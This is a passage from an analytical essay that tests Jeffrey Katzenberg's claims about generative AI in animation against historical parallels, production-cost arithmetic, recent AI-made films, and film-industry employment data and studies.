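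The victory was limited, because the money did not go far among well over 100,000 union members and did not bring back the cinema orchestras. Singers became bigger stars during the ban, partly by displacing the bands that used to employ them. In 1947 Congress outlawed the fund's original form by forbidding employers to pay into funds controlled solely by a union, and the musicians had to stop recording again for most of 1948 to get a replacement run by an independent trustee. Katzenberg could also fairly say that Petrillo was fighting over terms, since he lifted the ban as soon as the companies agreed to pay.

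The situations in 1929 and 1942 differed mostly in what employers still needed from musicians. A cinema owner with a sound projector no longer needed the pit orchestra, but a record company needed new records every month, and almost every professional player in the country belonged to Petrillo's union.

### The Luddites

Pearl defends the Luddites as desperate people with precise aims, and quotes a speech Lord Byron gave to the House of Lords in 1812, when Parliament was about to make frame-breaking punishable by death. Byron said that "nothing but absolute want" could have driven honest workers to such acts.

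Historians now largely accept this view, at least about the Luddites of Nottinghamshire, where the movement began in 1811. The stocking frames they smashed were not new. The design dated from 1589, and the knitters worked on the frames themselves. They were angry with employers who cut rates, hired people without apprenticeships, and used the frames to make shoddy stockings, and they often left the frames of better employers alone. In a 1952 essay on machine breakers, Eric Hobsbawm called this kind of wrecking "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters had few legal alternatives, because joining together to demand higher wages was a crime.

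Yorkshire fits the popular picture better. The croppers there, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked machines that did replace them. The movement was also bloodier than Pearl suggests. Two months after Byron's speech, Yorkshire Luddites shot dead the mill owner William Horsfall. The government sent thousands of troops to the textile districts and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Some Nottingham employers had raised their rates for a while, but the croppers' trade disappeared.

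Many of the original Luddites would therefore belong in the same group as the pit musicians, with whom Katzenberg contrasts them. Unlike the musicians, the Luddites broke the law and the army pursued them.

### From pencils to computers

Katzenberg's own industry, animation, should provide his best evidence, because it is his most recent case and the closest to AI animation, and he made some of the decisions himself. In June 2025 he told the Axios audience that there had "never been more jobs" in animation, though they were different jobs. Kirsner reports no figures to support the claim.

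In hand-drawn films, a lead animator drew the main poses of a movement, assistants called inbetweeners drew the frames between those poses, clean-up artists turned rough drawings into finished lines, and inkers and painters added the colour. In computer animation, other specialists build a digital figure and give it joints and controls. An animator then sets the figure's main poses, and software calculates the frames between them, which the animator corrects. A lead animator's knowledge of weight and timing was still useful in computer animation. Much less of what inbetweeners and clean-up artists knew was still useful, because the software did much of their old work.

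The change also began earlier than Katzenberg tends to say. His memory of the cels in *Beauty and the Beast* and *The Lion King* can't be quite right, because Disney had stopped painting cels for its features by then. Starting with *The Rescuers Down Under* in 1990, five years before *Toy Story*, it scanned the pencil drawings and coloured them on computers, using a system it had developed with Pixar. That ended most hand inking and painting at Disney while Katzenberg was running the studio. Some of the painters learned to colour on a screen, but he doesn't mention them in his story about frightened animators who should have picked up the new pencil.

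DreamWorks gave up hand-drawn films in 2003, after *Sinbad* lost a great deal of money. It moved some of its best people to computer animation, including James Baxter, who had animated Belle in *Beauty and the Beast* and went on to work on *Shrek 2*. Disney had been cutting its animation staff since 2001, and it trained some of those who remained to use computers for *Chicken Little*. In early 2004 it closed its Florida studio, cutting about 250 jobs. The artists there were still good at their work and still had an audience, having recently made *Lilo & Stitch*, one of Disney's few hits of the period.

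Disney's executives had reasons besides technology for giving up hand-drawn animation. *Treasure Planet*, an expensive film that mixed drawing and computer imagery, had failed in 2002, and the studio was trying to save money. They also seem to have concluded that audiences preferred the look of computer animation, though Pixar's films may have done better mainly because they had better stories. Disney went back to hand drawing for *The Princess and the Frog* in 2009, which suggests some doubt about the decision.

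Katzenberg says that the artists who learned the computer thrived. Some did, but studios decided whom to retrain, and they had good reason to choose the people they already valued most. If the retrained artists did better afterwards, that is partly because their employers wanted to keep them. An inbetweener in Florida could have been eager to learn and still received no offer of retraining. Computer skills also did not protect people for long. In January 2015 DreamWorks Animation, which Katzenberg still ran, announced about 500 job cuts and closed the northern California studio that had made *Shrek*.

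His claim about total employment may well be right, because animation has expanded into games, visual effects and streaming series, and into many more countries. But total employment could have doubled even if every one of the Florida artists had left the business. Judging how the change affected them would require following the same artists for several years and counting how many retrained, took a pay cut or left. Katzenberg was better placed than almost anyone to collect those numbers for DreamWorks, and including them would have strengthened his letter.

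### What can such parallels prove?

Katzenberg picked technologies that succeeded, which makes it easy to believe that people who hold out against a new tool will regret it. He could have used the same precedents to argue for 3D films around 2009, when he was Hollywood's leading champion of them. He presented 3D as the next great change after sound and colour, and DreamWorks Animation committed to making all its films that way. American audiences lost interest within a few years, and directors who had ignored 3D lost very little.

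AI is a better candidate than 3D was. 3D made films more expensive and audiences had to pay extra to see them, whereas AI may make films cheaper, just as sound saved money for cinema owners who had been paying an orchestra. An employer may adopt a technology that saves money even if viewers are indifferent to it. But this argument depends on how large the savings are, and stories about Sousa can't establish that.

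Sousa's campaign and the recording ban prove that creative workers can win payments from an industry built on a new technology, but not how often this happens. Working that out would require counting the failures too, including campaigns nobody now remembers. Katzenberg's most detailed example of job loss is itself a failure.

AI may also differ from earlier machines in how much work it leaves for people. Sound equipment could not run itself, so it needed projectionists and sound editors, and computer animation needed people to build and light the figures. Much of the new work consisted of tasks the machines left undone. A video model might do the old task and much of the new work too. It may also leave more undone than its makers expect, but the number of projectionists hired in 1931 is a poor guide to how many people an AI studio will need.

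The biggest difference between AI and the earlier technologies is how they were made. Nobody needed a cinema violinist's past performances to build a loudspeaker, and Pixar's software did not learn to animate from Disney's drawings. Unlike the violinist, an artist whose work was used to train a video model can object to that use as well as to losing her job. The law may or may not recognise her objection to the use, but morally, at least, it is close to Sousa's complaint about the company that bought one copy of his march.

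But the same fact may leave her with less power than Petrillo's musicians had. Their ban worked because record companies could not make new records out of old ones. A developer that has already trained a model on her drawings can keep producing new pictures after she stops drawing.

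## Has AI cut the cost of animation by 90%?

Katzenberg's promise of more films depends on production becoming much cheaper. At a Bloomberg conference in Singapore on 9 November 2023, he said that in his day "it took 500 artists five years to make a world-class animated movie". Cartoon Brew also quotes his prediction about AI: "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now." That three-year period ended on 9 November 2026.

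An artist-year is the work of one artist for one year. Five hundred artists working for five years supply 2,500 artist-years, so Katzenberg was forecasting fewer than 250. A studio could reach 250 with 50 artists over five years, or with 500 artists over six months. Cartoon Brew's headline referred to AI cutting both labour and production time by 90%, which could mean a tenth of the artists working for a tenth of the time. That would be 25 artist-years, a cut of 99%.

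Other reporters turned the forecast into one about money. TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI* is an example, although the remarks it quotes are about how many artists and years a film takes. A film's budget also pays for actors, music, managers and computers, and the AI that replaces artists costs money too. The artists' labour could therefore fall by 90% while the budget fell by much less. A producer could also shorten the schedule without saving any labour by hiring twice as many people for half as long.

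Katzenberg's starting figure of 500 artists for five years was probably too high, because a small group works on a film's story for a long time before most of the animators arrive. DreamWorks Animation had about 2,200 employees of all kinds at the end of 2014 and was releasing two or three films a year, which suggests roughly 700 to 1,100 employee-years per film, plus some work it bought from a studio in India. If the true figure is closer to 1,000 artist-years, a 90% cut would leave 100, and a film that used 240 would pass Katzenberg's test without achieving the saving he described.

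### How studios make an animated film

Large studios make computer-animated films in roughly the same stages, known together as the production pipeline. The stages overlap, and directors often send work back to an earlier one.

| Stage | What people do | What AI tools can do |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Write the script and draw storyboards, which editors cut into a rough version of the film | Suggest plots and dialogue, or sketch a scene from a description |
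| Design | Draw and paint the characters and places | Turn a sketch into a finished-looking painting, or produce variations on it |
| Modelling | Build characters, props and sets as 3D objects | Build a rough 3D object from a picture, often with a surface that needs repair |
| Rigging | Give each character joints and controls | Place the joints and estimate how the skin should follow them |
| Layout | Position the characters and the camera | Mock up a shot as video, or propose a camera move |
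| Animation | Pose the characters and refine their movements | Copy movement from ordinary video of an actor, or fill in movement between poses |
| Lighting | Place and colour the lights | Suggest a scheme based on a reference picture |
| Rendering | Set up the computers that calculate each final picture | Clean up a grainy picture, so the computers can stop calculating sooner |
| Compositing | Combine layers of the picture and correct faults | Separate figures from backgrounds and remove blemishes |

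Studios were already using machine learning to clean up rendered pictures before Katzenberg made his forecast, so the savings from that tool can't account for much of any fall in cost since 2023.

Other stages are slow for reasons that faster tools only partly address. In November 1993 Disney, where Katzenberg was still in charge of films, stopped production of *Toy Story* because the story wasn't working, and Pixar spent months rewriting it. Pixar's artists could draw storyboards quickly enough, but they needed time to find out that Woody was unpleasant and decide what to do about it. An AI tool might have helped by letting them see a bad version sooner, but they would still have needed to recognise it as bad and think of a better one.

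### Making the final picture with AI

A producer can use AI at one stage and leave the rest of the pipeline alone. Arcana Labs, an AI studio, plans to do this with a family film called *The Furry Wild West*, using AI only at the animation stage, according to *AI Studio Arcana Labs to Produce Family Animated Feature* (Cheng, 2026). A video model can instead produce the finished picture directly, so nobody has to model, rig, light or render anything. That could save far more, but it takes away some of the control those stages provide.

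In ordinary computer animation, a character is a stored 3D object, so her nose has the same shape in every shot. If the director wants her to raise her arm a little higher, an animator moves the arm and the computer renders the shot again, with the set and lights unchanged.

A video model generates the whole picture together, with no separate arm or lamp to adjust. If a film-maker changes the description to raise an arm and runs the model again, the arm may go up, but the curtains may also change colour. *AI 视频榜全球第二，藏着一家新影视公司的野心* (2026), by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, explains that this matters so much in a full-length film because hundreds or thousands of shots have to fit together. A director may approve a character's design but want different light, or keep the set but change how someone moves, and each revision has to preserve everything already approved.

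Film-makers have several ways round this. They can give the model reference pictures of a character, mark the part of the frame they want to change, or fine-tune the model by training it further on a small set of pictures so that it learns a particular look. They can also animate a rough version by hand and have the model paint over it.

*Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short film from Google DeepMind about a woman kept awake by noise, combined the last two methods. Its director, Connie Qin He, had worked on Pixar's *Inside Out 2* (Foley, 2026, *From Pixar to DeepMind*). Lang (2026), in *2027 Oscars Short*, reports that artists made the storyboards, designs, and 2D and 3D animation, then used models fine-tuned on their own concept art to create the final painterly images. This kept much of the usual pipeline and labour. The director told Lang that the team wanted a very specific painted style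 in motion and had "no playbook to follow". AI appealed to her because it offered a look that would have been hard to get otherwise, so the film is weak evidence for or against savings.

The cruder method is to generate many clips and keep the good ones. The makers of *Hell Grind*, a fantasy film from the AI video company Higgsfield, generated more than 16,000 clips to get 253 finished shots, or about 63 clips per shot, according to No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film*. Some of the rejected clips were probably experiments rather than failures, but someone still had to review them. In his Singapore talk, Katzenberg predicted that writing prompts would become "a creative commodity". On this film, choosing among the clips must have been at least as much work as writing the prompts.

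### The arithmetic of a 90% cut

Suppose AI affects a share *s* of a film's cost and makes that part *k* times cheaper. The fraction of the original cost that remains is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

The first term is the cost of the work AI doesn't affect, and the second is the reduced cost of the work it does. If AI makes 60% of the work ten times cheaper, then *s* is 0.6 and *k* is 10, so the remaining cost is 0.4 + 0.06, or 46% of the original. The 60% is an illustration, since studios rarely publish their costs by stage.

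| Share of cost affected | Half the price | A tenth of the price | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% remains | 73% remains | 70% remains |
| 60% | 70% remains | 46% remains | 40% remains |
| 90% | 55% remains | 19% remains | 10% remains |

AI can cut the cost of animation by 90% only if it affects at least 90% of the budget, and at exactly 90% the affected work would have to become free. If AI makes work ten times cheaper, it has to do so for every part of the budget, including music and accounting. Computer engineers call the same relationship Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program has little effect if the computer spends most of its time on the rest.

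The formula also works for labour if *s* is a share of artist-years. Katzenberg's forecast is a little easier to meet on this measure, which excludes composers and accountants, but someone still has to write the story, direct the film and reject shots that need more work.

The real saving can be smaller than the formula suggests because the AI itself costs money, including for clips that nobody uses, and because film-makers tend to spend what they save on better pictures. The computer scientist Jim Blinn observed long ago that the time needed to render a frame stays about the same as computers get faster, because artists keep asking for more detail. Budgets at Katzenberg's own studios rose even as computers made many tasks cheaper. Disney spent about $45 million on the hand-drawn *The Lion King* (1994). DreamWorks spent about $60 million on *Shrek* (2001) and about $160 million on *Shrek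 the Third* (2007), far more than inflation would explain.

### What Netflix and Disney have disclosed

The best-known example of a large saving on a small part of a production comes from Netflix. Ted Sarandos, its co-chief executive, told investors in July 2025 that the makers of *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science fiction series, had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said they finished the sequence ten times faster than they could have with ordinary visual effects tools, and that it would otherwise have been too expensive for the show's budget.

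If cost fell as much as time, *k* was 10, as Katzenberg would have hoped. But *s* was tiny. If the sequence had accounted for 2% of the budget, making it ten times cheaper would have saved 1.8%. By Sarandos's account, AI gave the producers a better scene but didn't make the series cheaper, because without AI they would have left the sequence out.

That autumn Netflix told shareholders about two more uses of AI. Film-makers had used it to make characters look younger in the opening of *Happy Gilmore 2*, and the producers of the Spanish series *Billionaires' Bunker* had used it to try out ideas for costumes and sets before filming. All three are live-action productions that used AI for a limited task and were otherwise made in the ordinary way.

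Disney announced a much broader agreement with Adobe on 9 November 2026, the day Katzenberg's three years ended. Lang (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art*, describes a multi-year arrangement to train custom models on Disney's own characters and films. One tool turns hand-drawn sketches into fully rendered concept art. Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs the theme parks, already uses it. Disney's StudioLAB will work with Adobe on experimental ways of producing films.

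Using AI for concept art is unlikely to cut a film's cost by 90%, because a few artists make it before the studio hires most of the crew. If design took 5% of a film's budget and the new tool made it free, the film would still cost 95% as much as before. Better concept art might save more indirectly, by helping a director settle on a look before anyone builds the wrong set. Even so, a studio about to make films with a tenth of the labour probably wouldn't start with drawings for its parks. Disney's plans may be more advanced than its announcements, and it has reasons to be discreet during layoffs.

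### Films from the AI studios

The large savings come from companies that use AI for every image in a film. In the most extreme case, a team of 15 in Kazakhstan made *Hell Grind* on Higgsfield's platform, "purportedly in just 14 days", according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. Higgsfield put the cost at about $500,000 and estimated that a comparable film would cost $50 million by traditional methods, which would be a 99% saving.

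Fourteen days of work by 15 people comes to less than one artist-year. But Love Horror's *‘Hell Grind’ Unveils First Fully AI-Generated Fantasy Trailer* describes the 14 days as a "generation period", which would leave out at least some of the writing and preparation. Higgsfield's communications lead told Screen Daily that the script remained fundamentally human-driven, and people presumably wrote it before the 14 days began. Even if each of the 15 had worked another six months, the total would be under ten artist-years for a 95-minute film. The omitted work would have to be much larger than that to bring the total near 250 artist-years.

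The budget is harder to accept. About $400,000 of it went on computing, which left no more than $100,000 for everything else, or less than $7,000 for each member of the team. The team may have worked for low pay, or Higgsfield may have left out some salaries. A writer for the website No Film School believed the total reflected what it cost, or would cost, to generate the clips on Higgsfield. Higgsfield sells access to AI video, so the film also advertises its product. The $50 million is Higgsfield's own estimate of what the film would have cost to make conventionally, which nobody was going to do.

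The same figures give a rough cost for the repeated attempts. According to Love Horror, the 253 shots and 16,000 clips covered only the first 25 minutes. At that rate, the whole film would have needed about 61,000 clips, each using $6 to $7 of computing. A finished shot lasts about six seconds on average and took 63 clips, which cost a little over $400. If a more demanding director wanted ten times as many attempts, computing for the whole film would cost $4 million, which is still very little by Hollywood's standards. The time the director would need to review the clips would be a more serious problem.

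Higgsfield presented the film in May 2026 at a side event near the Cannes festival, and some reporters mistakenly wrote that it was part of the festival. Creative Bloq compared this to a band playing in the back room of a Glastonbury pub and claiming to have played "at Glastonbury". It was unsure how far to trust Higgsfield's other statements, which seems fair.

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* can more plausibly be called a finished commercial film. It opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* called this the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature. According to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), its director, Zack London, says that about 31 people worked on it and that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. Human actors provided the voices.

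If all 31 worked for the whole year, they supplied 31 artist-years, or about 47 if an ordinary week is 40 hours. That is less than 2% of Katzenberg's 2,500 and less than 7% of the lowest estimate of what DreamWorks used. London's figures also seem more believable than Higgsfield's, because he gave them to show how much work the film took and so had little reason to understate the labour. Inquisitr quotes him denying that he had simply clicked a button.

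The film is a different sort from the ones Katzenberg meant. Cheng (2026) describes it as an anthology in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, and separate stories need less consistency than a film that follows the same characters throughout. A shifting, uncanny look may also be less of a problem in a dystopia than in a comedy about a family of bears. London compares AI to a new form of computer imagery that lets his team do things that would be "prohibitively expensive to do any other way". As with the collapsing building in *The Eternaut*, the likely alternative was not to do those things at all.

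### Cheap films without AI

Comparing the cost of a small AI film with that of a Hollywood film confuses the savings from AI with the savings from being small. eWeek's *Hollywood's Latest AI Experiment* puts the cost of many animated features at $100 million to $200 million. *Flow*, a wordless Latvian film, cost about €3.5 million. Director Gints Zilbalodis and his team made it with Blender, a free 3D program, and used no generative AI. It won the Oscar for best animated feature in 2025.

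*Flow* cost at least 96% less than eWeek's figure for a typical film. Its makers accepted simpler surfaces, did without dialogue and had no Hollywood salaries to pay. An AI studio that makes similar choices will also save a lot of money, but not all of the savings will come from the video model. *Flow* took more than five years to make, though, and AI might have shortened that considerably.

A proper test would compare two versions of the same film, made to the same standard by similar teams, with only one team using AI. Nobody is likely to pay for that. A cheaper substitute would be for a studio to publish the hours it spent on each stage of two similar films, one made before it adopted AI and one made afterwards, preferably a sequel to the first.

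### Films planned for 2027

*Critterz*, a cartoon about woodland creatures, was supposed to allow a more direct comparison with Hollywood. OpenAI backed it to show what its tools could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI backs Critterz to show generative AI can deliver* describes the original plan for artists to feed their drawings into AI tools and finish the film in about nine months, instead of the usual three years, for less than $30 million.

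At $30 million, *Critterz* would cost 70% less than a film with a $100 million budget and 85% less than one with a $200 million budget. Nine months instead of three years would be a 75% cut in time. These would be enormous savings, but a project intended to advertise AI was planning for less than 90% on both measures. (The producers gave no number of artist-years, so it could still meet Katzenberg's forecast on labour.)

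They missed even that schedule. Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reports that the film missed its planned debut at Cannes in May because OpenAI had shut down Sora and the producers had to look for another partner. They now hope to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Production was under way by September 2025, so the film would take at least sixteen months instead of nine, although part of that time may be spent waiting for a distributor.

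The delay showed that relying on one company's video model carries a risk that is easy to miss in a budget. If the owner withdraws the model, the team can't keep using it and may find that no other model reproduces the same look. A studio that builds its characters as 3D objects owns the files and can usually move them to other software. Disney had a similar disappointment on a larger scale when its planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI collapsed along with Sora, before any money changed hands. Producers can reduce the risk by running a model on their own computers, but they need one that is good enough and whose owner allows it.

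Utopai Studios, a Californian company that began in 2022 making 3D environments for games and film planning, has the most ambitious programme, with three films and two series planned for 2027. One is *The Most Serious Fart*, an animated family feature due that summer about a solemn fart named Siegfried who wants people to think better of him. 爱范儿's *全球最大独立 AI 原生影视公司，要打造AI 版 Disney* (2026), an admiring profile, lists a crew with experience at major studios, including Joe Stillman, one of the Oscar-nominated writers of *Shrek*, and John Lee, an art director who worked on *Coraline*.

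Utopai's technology is competitive. At the end of September its own video model, Utopai X, ranked second on a leaderboard for video with sound run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Viewers there compare two clips made from the same description, without knowing which model made which. This is a good test of a clip, but it can't show whether the model will draw Siegfried the same way in 900 shots, or what happens when the director asks for one small change. The film itself will be better evidence on both, and if Utopai publishes its costs, it may finally be possible to compare an AI feature with conventional ones.

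### Was Katzenberg right?

On the evidence available when his three years ended, Katzenberg was wrong about the films he had in mind. Among the best-documented productions, no studio had finished a film on the scale of *Shrek* with a tenth of the usual labour. Netflix and Disney have described tools that help with particular tasks, but savings on those tasks can't add up to 90%. Higgsfield claims to have saved 99% on *Hell Grind*, but only against its own estimate of what such a film would otherwise cost. The makers of *Critterz* promised savings of less than 90% in both money and time, and they are late.

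Katzenberg was right that AI would greatly reduce the work needed to make a feature-length film. By 2026 a few dozen people could make one in a year or less with AI producing every image, which took far fewer than 250 artist-years. Video models could produce only a few seconds of unsteady footage in November 2023, and many animators who dismissed his forecast would not have expected this much progress. Whether these films fulfil the forecast depends on the meaning of "world-class", which Katzenberg didn't define. London's film had been in one cinema for a day by 5 December.

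More charitably, Katzenberg's "three years from now" could refer to films that studios start in November 2026 rather than films they have finished by then. Most studio features released in 2026 were already in production when he spoke, so tools that became good enough only a year or two later would have had little effect on them. On that reading, nobody can settle the question before about 2028. But Katzenberg gave a short deadline to an audience of business people, many of whom would have taken him to mean that the saving would be visible by now.

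His letter's promise of more films would be plausible even if AI only halved the cost of animation. If AI cut the cost of 60% of the work by 90%, a $100 million film would cost $46 million, and a studio could make two for the price of one. His new animation studio could provide far better evidence than his 2023 forecast if he publishes how many people work on its first film, for how long, and how much they spend on computing.

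## Would cheaper films mean more work?

In the letter Katzenberg promised that "more films will get made, not fewer". Two days later he told Waxman that "there will be more jobs", which doesn't follow. The amount of work in the industry depends on two numbers:

total work = number of films × work per film

If the work in each film falls to a tenth, as Katzenberg forecast in 2023, studios must make ten times as many films to employ the same number of people. If AI cuts only 60% of the work to a tenth, each film still takes 46% of the original work, and studios must make about 2.2 times as many. If output grows by less than the required amount, studios will make more films but employ fewer people.

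Animation grew after *Toy Story*, but computers had not cut the labour in each film to anywhere near a tenth of its earlier level. DreamWorks Animation still used roughly 700 to 1,100 employee-years per film in 2014, so each extra film meant hundreds of jobs, compared with about 31 jobs for an extra film on the scale of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*.

### What limits the number of films

A studio also pays to market and distribute its films, and AI reduces those costs less than it reduces production costs. Suppose a studio spends $2 billion a year on films that each cost $100 million to make and another $100 million to release. (These round numbers are illustrative, though big studio films often cost about $100 million to promote.) The table assumes that labour falls in line with production cost and that the studio spends everything it saves on more films.

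| Production cost per film | Films the studio can afford | Films needed to keep employment level | Production work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| $46 million | 13.7 | 21.7 | 63% |
| $10 million | 18.2 | 100 | 18% |

Even this studio, which keeps none of the savings, would employ far fewer people. It could raise its total budget if cheaper films were more profitable. AI may also help make trailers and posters, but much of a marketing budget buys advertising space, which would probably become more expensive if twice as many films were competing for it.

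Viewers' time is also limited. Someone who watches a film every Saturday won't start watching ten a week because films are cheaper to make. Extra films would mostly have to draw viewers from other films or win them back from social media, which has been taking viewers from traditional film and television.

In many industries, lower costs increase sales because companies cut their prices. But film prices hardly depend on budgets. Cinemas charge about the same for a $5 million film as for a $200 million one, and a streaming subscriber pays one monthly fee for everything. In November 2025 Paramount was planning to release at least 15 films in 2026, up from eight a year, and eventually 20. Screen Daily reported that Paramount was also about to raise the price of its streaming service. The studio was funding its growth by spending $1.5 billion more on films and programmes, according to Broadcast's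 *Paramount Skydance to up content spend by $1.5bn in 2026*.

Paramount's targets of 15 and 20 films, up from eight, give a rough idea of how a studio's growth could affect employment. If each film took 46% of the usual labour, 15 films would need 14% less work than the original eight, but 20 would need 15% more. If each took 10%, 20 films would provide only as much work as two did before. Katzenberg's promise of jobs is therefore most plausible if films need far more labour than he forecast.

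A studio could also spend its savings on something other than new films. David Ellison, who runs Paramount and its parent company, told a finance conference in March 2026 that AI might let the company make a film "15 times, 20 times" and learn from audiences which version worked. Barmack (2026), in *David Ellison’s AI Plan*, expects every union and director to oppose this. Preparing the versions would create some work, but they would share most of their story and designs, and the public would still get one film.

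### Film and television jobs since 2022

The official count of American film and video production jobs comes from a monthly survey of employers. The figures below are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026).

| Month | Jobs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Highest point |
| January 2023 | 233,400 | Four months before the writers' strike |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Last month before the strike |
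| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors still on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Recovery after the strikes |
| November 2024 | 196,800 | Last month before OpenAI released Sora to the public |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary figure |

Production lost about 104,000 jobs between October 2022 and February 2026, or 36%. Cinema employment barely changed over the same period.

More recent figures cover a wider category that also includes cinemas and sound recording. *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 1,100 Jobs in March* (TheWrap, 2026) reports that this category had 350,700 jobs in March 2025 and 337,400 a year later. By June 2026 it had fallen to 321,700, according to *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* (Manfredi, 2026). The latest national data, for November, are for the whole information sector, which lost 109,000 jobs in twelve months (Wolf Street, *Where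 Are the Jobs?*, 2026). That sector includes telephone companies and software publishers, so its total is a poor guide to film employment.

Comparing job figures from before and after a government revision makes the decline look worse than it was. In December 2025, the official estimate for the wider category was 392,000 jobs in November, a number preserved in *All Employees, Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries*, a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. The government then revised its estimates sharply downwards. Subtracting the June 2026 figure from the old one gives a loss of 70,000 jobs in seven months, but most of that difference comes from the revision.

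Los Angeles has done particularly badly. Its film and sound recording jobs fell by about a third, from an average of 149,900 in 2022 to 101,100 in 2025, according to FRED's *All Employees*. Behind-the-camera workers have logged 36% fewer hours since 2022, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by The Washington Times (2026). Hours are a useful measure because film workers can stay employed but have much less work.

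None of these figures isolates animation. The monthly survey groups animators at film studios with electricians and caterers, and it leaves out the self-employed, who do a lot of animation work. The Animation Guild, which represents animation workers in Los Angeles, said during its 2024 contract negotiations that about a third of its members had lost a job in the previous year. The union had a reason to emphasize losses because it was seeking protections, and many of those members may have found other work, but the figure suggests that animation suffered at least as much as the rest of the industry.

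### Did AI cause the losses?

The timing makes it hard to blame AI for most of the job losses. Production employment had fallen by 92,300 by November 2024, nearly nine-tenths of the total decline through February 2026. Video models available before then were seldom good enough for studio work. Some concept artists and writers may have lost jobs to image generators and chatbots, which were in use earlier, but those tools can't plausibly explain why 55,700 production jobs disappeared in the three months after October 2022.

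The end of the streaming boom explains much more. Netflix, Disney and their rivals had been spending heavily on new programmes to attract subscribers, and the television network FX counted a record 599 scripted American series in 2022. Subscriptions didn't cover the cost, so the companies cut back. The strikes then stopped most scripted production for months in 2023. Employment recovered only to about 233,000 after the strikes ended, and it soon started falling again because the studios were ordering less.

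Production has also been leaving Los Angeles for other states and countries, often because governments there offer tax credits. The number of days of on-location filming in the city fell from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025. California has responded with larger credits of its own, but FilmLA's *California Film Tax Incentives Continue to Create Job Opportunities in Scripted Production* (2026) put filming in the second quarter of 2026 at 4,711 days, 12.7% below the year before. (FilmLA is the organisation that handles filming permits.)

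These figures allow a rough test of whether AI is letting film-makers work with much smaller crews. If it were, employment should have fallen faster than filming, but between 2022 and 2025 filming in Los Angeles fell by 46% and employment by 33%. The test has clear weaknesses, because the permits don't cover studio stages or animation, and a producer who generates a street with AI no longer needs a permit to film one. Still, the city's job losses are no larger than the decline in filming would suggest.

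Visual effects companies also had money troubles. Technicolor, which owned the effects company MPC and had thousands of employees around the world, collapsed in February 2025. Its chief executive blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, the writers' strike and an expensive corporate reorganisation.

The economics writer Politano makes a better case against AI in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026). He calculates that American creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, with every digital branch shrinking while live entertainment grows. AI would cause this pattern, because it can produce a picture or a song but can't yet replace an evening at a theatre. Social media would cause it too, by taking viewers and advertising from films, magazines and television. Politano acknowledges that AI's share is extremely difficult to prove, partly because media companies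 are reluctant to discuss using it. Two days later, Futurism covered the same losses under a much bolder headline, *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026).

AI may account for more of the recent losses than of the earlier ones. The wider category lost 15,700 jobs between March and June 2026, when video models were much better than they had been in 2024. Three months of data is too little to identify a cause, especially with the owners of Paramount and Warner Bros. preparing to merge.

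### What the studies found

The best-known forecast of job displacement in animation comes from *Future Unscripted* (2024), a survey of 300 entertainment executives and managers. The Animation Guild and three other artists' organisations paid the consultancy CVL Economics to produce it. Three-quarters of respondents said that generative AI had already helped their divisions to cut, reduce or merge jobs. From the responses, CVL estimated that AI would disrupt about 204,000 entertainment jobs within three years, including 118,500 in film, television and animation.

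That deadline is about the same as Katzenberg's, and the estimate has a similar weakness because it depended on executives guessing what a new technology would let them do. "Disrupt" covered jobs that changed or merged as well as jobs that vanished, so employment data can't easily confirm or refute the estimate. The sponsors had an interest in alarming figures, and Katzenberg has an interest in cheerful ones. The survey is more useful as evidence of what managers wanted from AI in late 2023, before the tools could do much of it.

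Otis College of Art and Design in Los Angeles came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Its *Creative Disruption* (2026) found that California's film, television and sound employment had fallen by 29.6% since late 2022, and that AI was not responsible. The economists Patrick Adler and Taner Osman did the research using payroll records, three indexes of occupations' exposure to AI, and more than 20 interviews with people in visual effects, animation, editing and software. The Snap Foundation and Sony Pictures are among the funders of the college's creative economy research, according to its annual update (Otis College, 2026).

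Their main statistical method, shift-share analysis, divides a change in employment into three parts. The first is the change that would have happened if the state's creative industries had grown as fast as the whole American economy. The second is the additional change if they had followed the same industries nationally. The third is the remainder, which the researchers attribute to conditions in California. They attribute about half of the 114,000 creative jobs lost in the state to industry trends and half to Californian conditions such as high costs.

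This method can show whether California did worse than other places, but it can't separate AI from other causes. If studios in every state replaced a tenth of their animators with AI, those losses would be counted as part of the industry trend, along with losses from the end of the streaming boom. The researchers also checked whether the occupations most exposed to AI had lost the most jobs, and found that these occupations had grown faster than total state employment. That is better evidence, but the indexes used to measure exposure don't suit animation well. One dates from 2021 and another from 2023, and the third measures which tasks large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could automate. A video model that can light a scene may threaten jobs that all three indexes rate as fairly safe.

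The interviews reveal more about artists' daily work. None of the interviewees said that AI had replaced a whole role, and the owner of one effects company described a television production where 15 artists were correcting AI's mistakes, which cost enough to wipe out the savings. But a video editor said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore," because the employer expected software to do the work. Not hiring an assistant is still displacement, but it is hard to find in records of layoffs.

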